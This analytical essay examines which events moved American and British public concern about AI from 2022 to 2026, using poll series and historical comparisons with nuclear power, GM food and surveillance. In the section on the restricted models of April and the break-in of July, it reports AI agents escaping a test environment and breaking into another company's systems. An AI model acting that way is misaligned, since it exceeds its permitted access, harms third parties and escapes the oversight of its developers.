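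Scientific information had very little effect on public concern about climate change. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) summarize their finding that routine research had no influence and that major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a slight one. Most advocacy also had little effect. The exception was Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which came out in May 2006 and raised concern strongly for about a year. Leading Republicans then began to question how serious the problem was, and concern fell.

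The findings are tentative. The data cover nine years, or only 36 quarters, which isn't much for separating so many causes. When the researchers added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, none of their explanations remained statistically significant. They argued, with good technical reasons, that this addition wasn't appropriate for their kind of data, but their results depend on leaving it out. Politicians both lead and follow public opinion, so some of the apparent effect of elite cues may be the public's influence on politicians.

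Later work supports the finding about politicians better than some of the other findings. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, extended the analysis to cover 2001 to 2013. They again found that elite cues affected public concern and scientific information didn't, but this time the weather also had an effect. The role of the economy is also in dispute. NCEL, an American network of environmental legislators, describes a later study that attributed the fall in concern during the recession to political leaders rather than the economy. The study found that people's views on climate change from 2008 to 2011 tended to shift with the environmental voting record of their member of Congress.

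### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, people reacted strongly without seeing many deaths. Chernobyl and BSE clearly killed people, but BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, and the other triggers caused no known deaths. The public often seems to have been reacting to the discovery that the people in charge had less control, or were less candid, than they had claimed.

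In each case, insiders also publicly opposed their colleagues or employers. Scientists at Harvard argued publicly with each other, Pusztai contradicted his own field, and Snowden leaked his employer's documents. Such disputes give reporters a story and allow ordinary people to object without claiming to be experts. But insiders disagree about most technologies, usually without much effect, so their disputes can explain only part of the change in public opinion.

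The table compares what happened to opinion with where people could influence a decision.

| Case | Opinion some years later | Where people could influence a decision | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Broad support, little knowledge | A city council | Local oversight, and NIH guidelines in a looser form |
| Nuclear power | More opposition in the United States | Referendums in some countries | Stricter safety rules, and closures in Italy |
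| GM food | Strong opposition | Supermarkets and EU approvals | Labelling and national bans on growing crops |
| Surveillance | Security ahead of civil liberties again | A law that was about to expire | An end to bulk collection of phone records |

Changes in public opinion and changes in policy were only loosely related. Congress restricted the NSA while the public was moving back towards favouring security, and Cambridge passed its ordinance without any sign of a change in national opinion. Nuclear power lost a great deal of support in the United States, but most existing plants stayed open. Whether people had a decision they could influence seems to have mattered at least as much as how many were worried, which fits the contrast between data centres and hacking tools.

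Alarm lasted longer in some cases than in others. Downs's cycle fits gene splicing and the Snowden disclosures well. It fits nuclear power less well, because opposition kept growing after the first shock faded, and it hardly fits GM food at all. How much people had to sacrifice may explain some of the difference. Giving up GM food was easy, while people who wanted to restrict surveillance had to accept what they saw as a greater risk of terrorism. Support for restricting AI models could last if the restrictions continue to have little effect on ordinary users, but it might weaken if they stop people from doing things they enjoy.

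It is also unclear whether experts calm the public by admitting a danger. Berg and his colleagues admitted early that gene splicing might be dangerous, and they kept most of their freedom to do research, despite some bitter local opposition. British ministers denied for years that beef was dangerous, and the public's distrust spread well beyond beef. The comparison favours candour, but gene splicing also turned out to be much safer than the scientists had feared. If a laboratory organism had escaped and killed people in 1977, their letter might now look like evidence that they had known the risk and gone ahead anyway.

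### The events that nobody remembers

All these cases are famous because they had consequences, so anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often accidents and disclosures change minds. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* makes the related point that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

In October 1966, years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a power reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. Neither accident is known to have killed anyone. The public hardly noticed the Fermi accident, and American utilities ordered more reactors in the next year than ever before. There was no mass evacuation, and no national anti-nuclear movement existed to publicize the accident. Pollsters asked little about nuclear power then, so a small change in opinion could have gone unrecorded.

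The Snowden disclosures also had a forerunner. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. A Washington Post and ABC News poll that week found that 63% thought this acceptable, although 53% said in a Newsweek poll that it went too far. Two phone companies disputed the report, and the newspaper later conceded that it couldn't confirm their part in the programme. In 2008 Congress still gave the government broader surveillance powers and protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. Snowden's disclosure of much the same thing led to a restriction in 2015. One difference was that he had supplied the court order itself, so officials could deny very little.

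## What has moved opinion about AI since 2022?

Most of the rise in American concern about AI came in the first eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the questions that pollsters have repeated since then, worry has either stayed near its 2023 level or dipped and recovered. The restricted models of April 2026 had no measured effect on opinion, and the warnings of September 2026 had less than the headlines suggested, except perhaps among liberals.

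These conclusions come from comparing answers to repeated poll questions with the dates of events. The method is good at ruling out explanations, because an event can't have caused a rise that came before it. It is much worse at confirming them, because several things usually happen between polls. A product launch, for example, tends to coincide with cues from elites about what to think of it.

### The rise of 2023

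Pew has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. The dates and totals come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the figures by age group come from its article on young adults.

| Poll | All adults | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
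| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise in concern since 2021 came between December 2022 and August 2023. The December poll began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, and concern was only a point higher than in 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording. So the launch didn't alarm people straight away, and their views changed over the following months, as more of them tried chatbots and read about them.

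People also heard warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the statement on extinction that Sam Altman and other senior figures in the field signed.

In Britain, more people came to see AI as a threat to humanity over roughly the same period. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% in 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. No other threat's share rose in those last 15 months. YouGov linked the increase to both ChatGPT and the warnings, but there was no poll in between that could separate their effects.

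Although AI had gained on other threats, Britons were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime (about one in ten did). Some of the unease about AI also predated ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from AI had already risen from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, before reaching 64% in 2023.

American polls allow a rough test of the May statement's own effect. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race on 3 April 2023, eight weeks before the statement came out. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the figure was 43%. The statement evidently didn't cause a lasting rise. It may have caused a brief one that had faded by November, or the April figure may already have been raised by the letter calling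 for a pause, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

The technology probably did more than the warnings to change opinion in 2023. Pew asked about AI in daily life without mentioning catastrophe, and the answers still shifted a great deal. When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 52% thought of everyday consequences, such as its effect on jobs, and 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential. In April 2023, YouGov also found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This result is only suggestive, since people who are fascinated by AI are more likely both to use it and to read the warnings.

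### A lull and a recovery

YouGov's question about the end of the human race has a less regular history than Pew's. The late-2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the last comes from YouGov's spring 2026 survey.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
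| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

The seven-point fall to 36% was too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about five points. The recovery was also too large to be chance. Concern was back at its level of three years earlier by the last poll, which ended on 2 April 2026, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

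A separate series from Gallup and Bentley University also shows a fall followed by a rise. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

Up to the end of 2024, this looks like Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which alarm gives way to boredom. But the cycle doesn't explain why worry came back without an obvious shock. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It was 46% in spring 2026. The rise in 2025 was spread over several polls, which suggests that people were accumulating bad impressions rather than reacting to one frightening event.

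Quinnipiac's polls are the most useful for ruling out possible causes. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September 2026 the figure was 53%. The whole increase therefore came before companies began restricting models, and none of the year's later events added to it.

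Expected job losses are the best candidate explanation for the recovery. In the same two Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected fewer jobs. These results are consistent if most of the shift happened in the spring and summer of 2025.

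Workers' fears for their own jobs and pay hardly changed, however. In YouGov's polls, 35% were concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. The expectation that other people would lose their jobs did grow.

### The young became more worried and the middle-aged less

Overall concern about AI in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023 because two shifts roughly cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

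Gallup found an even steeper rise among adults under 30 in the share who thought AI did more harm than good, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share in this group with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

Expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs evidently doesn't make everyone more worried about AI as a whole. In Pew's polls, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expect this rose slightly, from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while their general concern about AI fell. Among young people, who have good reason to worry about work as they start their careers, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

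Middle-aged people may be getting used to AI. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones (*AI could possibly end humanity*, New York Times, September 2026). Familiarity would account for the 50-to-64 group but not for adults under 30, who became more worried despite having had at least as much chance to get used to AI.

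### The restricted models of April and the break-in of July

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is well suited to testing whether the restricted models changed public opinion. It covers two rounds of interviews, the first between 17 February and 20 March and the second between 16 June and 19 July. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's restricted cyber model and the government order that took Fable 5 offline all came between the two rounds. Because 1,241 people took part in both, differences between the samples can't explain much of any change in opinion.

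| | Feb–March | June–July | Change (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes could easily be chance. The survey could detect a shift in opinion, since it found a large one on data centres. It rules out an effect as large as the one in 2023, but not a small one, because the margin of error allows for a rise of up to 2.4 points in the share expecting harm.

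People hadn't even heard more about AI, although most of the trade press and much of the technology industry had talked about little except Mythos for weeks. The share who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second.

The survey question was about AI's impact over ten years, so it could have missed people who became more afraid of hacking but nothing else. Mythos was most likely to affect that fear, but no pollster seems to have asked about AI hacking in the same words before and after April.

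In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Quinnipiac's question about everyday harm, asked in March and not again until September, showed no rise. The break-in had seemed more likely to change opinion than anything in April, because it was a real incident rather than a warning about one. Neither company knew about it at first, and Slovic's research suggests that people will read a small failure of this kind as a sign of something worse. But the victim was a company, and few people outside it could have felt any effect.

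### September's warnings

On 8 September 2026 David Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, warning that there would soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything". The news made headlines around the world, according to Broad and Metz. By the next day it had also reached Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in Humboldt County, California, which ran a reader poll titled *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026).

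Much of what followed consisted of public statements by prominent figures in AI and politics. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, echoed the warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay favouring a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace development, according to The Blaze. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning artificial superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he thought America should lead the race. There was also a White House accord on AI the same month.

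Nobody was hurt in these events, and no new system had failed. The resignation mattered because of what Coxon said. September therefore comes close to isolating whether warnings from prominent people can move opinion without a disaster to support them, although the president was giving the opposite cue, which makes their effect harder to judge.

Most people noticed when the companies said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. But nearly two-thirds of Americans had already said the same in February, so the executives were moving towards the public's view.

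### Was the rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll real?

The same Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March, The Straits Times reported. The warnings may not explain the increase.

A poll of 1,277 people never matches the whole population exactly, and comparing two polls adds the errors of both. If the August sample was about the same size, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is:

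√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The rise of 3 points is only about 1.6 times the standard error. By the usual convention, it would have to be about twice the standard error, or nearly 4 points, to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. If public opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Pollsters weight the sample to make it representative, which makes the uncertainty slightly larger.

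September's reading was the highest, which is also only weak evidence of a rise. If Reuters and Ipsos asked every month from March, there were seven readings, and the latest would be the highest one time in seven by chance.

Opinion may still have changed. If concern had risen by 3 points, polls of this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Detecting such a rise four times out of five would have required about 4,100 people in each poll. The result is what one would expect from a small increase, but it is also close to what one would expect from no increase.

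Another comparison suggests little change. In an October 2026 poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. Because the two polls were 14 months apart, they can't rule out a rise that had faded by October, or one that only made up for an earlier fall. But they are evidence against a large and lasting shift in September.

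### Why did YouGov find concern rising quickly?

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from 18–21 September, which overlapped with the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Its headline seems to contradict the steadier results, but there are at least three ways both could be right.

The first is that worried people became more worried. Suppose Marion, the invented survey respondent, was somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity in the spring and very concerned after the news about Coxon. She counts as concerned both times, so the total doesn't change even though her opinion did. There was no sign of such a shift before September, as the share of Americans who were *very* concerned about AI ending humanity was 19% in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. But the September warnings could have made worried people more worried.

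Timing may also explain some of the difference between the polls. YouGov conducted its interviews less than two weeks after the resignation, at the height of the coverage, whereas the October poll of voters came weeks later. Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly measured people's beliefs within minutes or hours, so a surge that disappeared by October would be consistent with their findings.

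The explanation with the most evidence is that one part of the public changed and another didn't. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, compares the new results with those from 2023:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals were slightly less worried than conservatives in 2023 but far more worried three years later. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their shift alone would raise the national figure by about five points. That increase is enough to justify YouGov's headline, though two ordinary polls could barely detect it. Because the comparison spans three years, it can't show how much of the change happened in September.

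Cues from political elites seem to have moved concern about climate change, but they explain only half of the split over AI. If conservatives were following President Trump, their concern should have fallen, and it didn't. They may have heard contradictory cues, since Steve Bannon, a close ally of the president, has called for federal action on AI. Liberals may be reacting less to the warnings than to who is president. Democrats were much more willing to accept government surveillance under President Obama than under President Bush, and many may find powerful AI more frightening under Trump.

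Liberals' greater concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean they rank it higher than conservatives do. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 12% of Democrats picked robots or AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. Democrats used one of their choices on climate change far more often, by 56% to 12%.

### Did the warnings change anything in Britain?

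Almost one in four British adults told Opinium in September that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings about it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Priya Minhas of Opinium concluded that the warnings were affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, also found growing worry. Together, the two polls are fair evidence that September's news had more effect in Britain than the American trends suggest it had in the United States.

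Opinium's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of why they changed a habit. Someone who used a chatbot less in September because she was on holiday may accept the explanation that the pollster offers. In Annenberg's American panel, reported AI use was already falling before September's warnings. Between spring and summer, the share who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who said they hadn't used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. If a pollster had asked those people in September whether the news had made them cut back, some would probably have said yes.

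The vast majority of the Britons who reported a change said they were using AI less, rather than giving it up. The companies have records of how often people used chatbots before and after 8 September, which would show whether use actually fell.

### Which events moved concern, and which moved salience?

Events since 2022 have affected the public's concern about AI differently from its salience, or how prominent the issue is in people's minds. The table gives the most reasonable reading of the evidence, which includes responses to Gallup's open-ended question about the country's most important problem.

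| Event or warnings | Effect on concern | Effect on awareness or salience |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first months and the warnings of spring 2023 | Large, and mostly lasting | AI rose among the extinction threats that Britons named |
| Stories about chatbots and teenage suicide, August 2025 | Unclear | Online searches for "AI regulation" picked up |
| Restricted models, April 2026 | None detected | None detected |
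| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | None detected | None detected |
| Resignation and calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Small or brief overall, perhaps larger among liberals | Wide awareness, but no rise in Gallup's figure |

Only the first row shows a clear effect on concern, and nothing in the table has led more than about 1% of Americans to name technology as the top problem. Gallup's September interviews may have been too early to capture the full effect of the resignation, but AI wasn't a leading issue in the October polls about the midterms either.

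AI has become a more salient issue on less demanding measures, such as Blue Rose Research's ranking of issues in January 2026. Like the rise in concern that Quinnipiac measured, this increase came before April. It coincided with growing fear of job losses, not with any of the dangerous capabilities that companies later restricted.

ChatGPT may have moved opinion more than the later events did because millions of people could try it for themselves. Hardly anyone outside the approved organisations has used Mythos, and those who read about Coxon's resignation could rely only on what he and others said. Other explanations are possible. For example, by 2026 people had been hearing warnings about AI for three years, and those most easily alarmed may have been alarmed already.

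In November the Center for AI Safety organised another public statement, this time calling Anthropic an unsafe company. All of these polls were taken before it. If the statement changes opinion, it will probably change trust in Anthropic rather than fear of AI, and a general question about AI's harms would not measure that.

### What the timing of polls can't show

Pew asks its question roughly once a year, so its polls would have missed a scare that began in September 2025 and ended by Christmas. The effect of the events of September 2026 may also fade before Pew asks again.

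Pollsters who ask more often tend to ask when AI is in the news. Public First began polling for Politico five days after Coxon resigned. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race just after the open letter of March 2023. A series built from such polls will include too many anxious weeks, so it can exaggerate how worried people usually are. It can also make a later poll, taken in a calmer week, look like a decline in concern.

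The resignation, Amodei's essay, his rivals' agreement, Trump's opposition and the White House accord came so close together in September that even perfectly timed national polls could not show which of them changed a particular person's mind. An experiment could test their effects separately by showing one group news of the resignation and another the essay. Researchers did something similar with catastrophe headlines, but nobody seems to have done it with the news of 2026.

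Individual answers also change a lot even when the totals are stable. Among people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice, the correlation between their two answers on AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people were choosing casually between "somewhat negative" and "equal", but others must have really become more or less worried, in roughly equal numbers.

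In its second round, Annenberg interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June, while Fable 5 was offline, and another 668 between 7 and 19 July, after the model had returned. This unplanned comparison would show whether the shutdown was on people's minds while it lasted. With samples this small, only a difference of at least about seven points would be detectable, but checking for one would take little work.

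Polls taken before an event are also a poor guide to how people will react to it. In a discussion at The Argument, its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, gave the example of abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls showed that Americans disliked the idea, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would become a priority for voters only after a crisis. There is a hint of this in The Argument's own polling, in which voters opposed banning automation in every industry except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.
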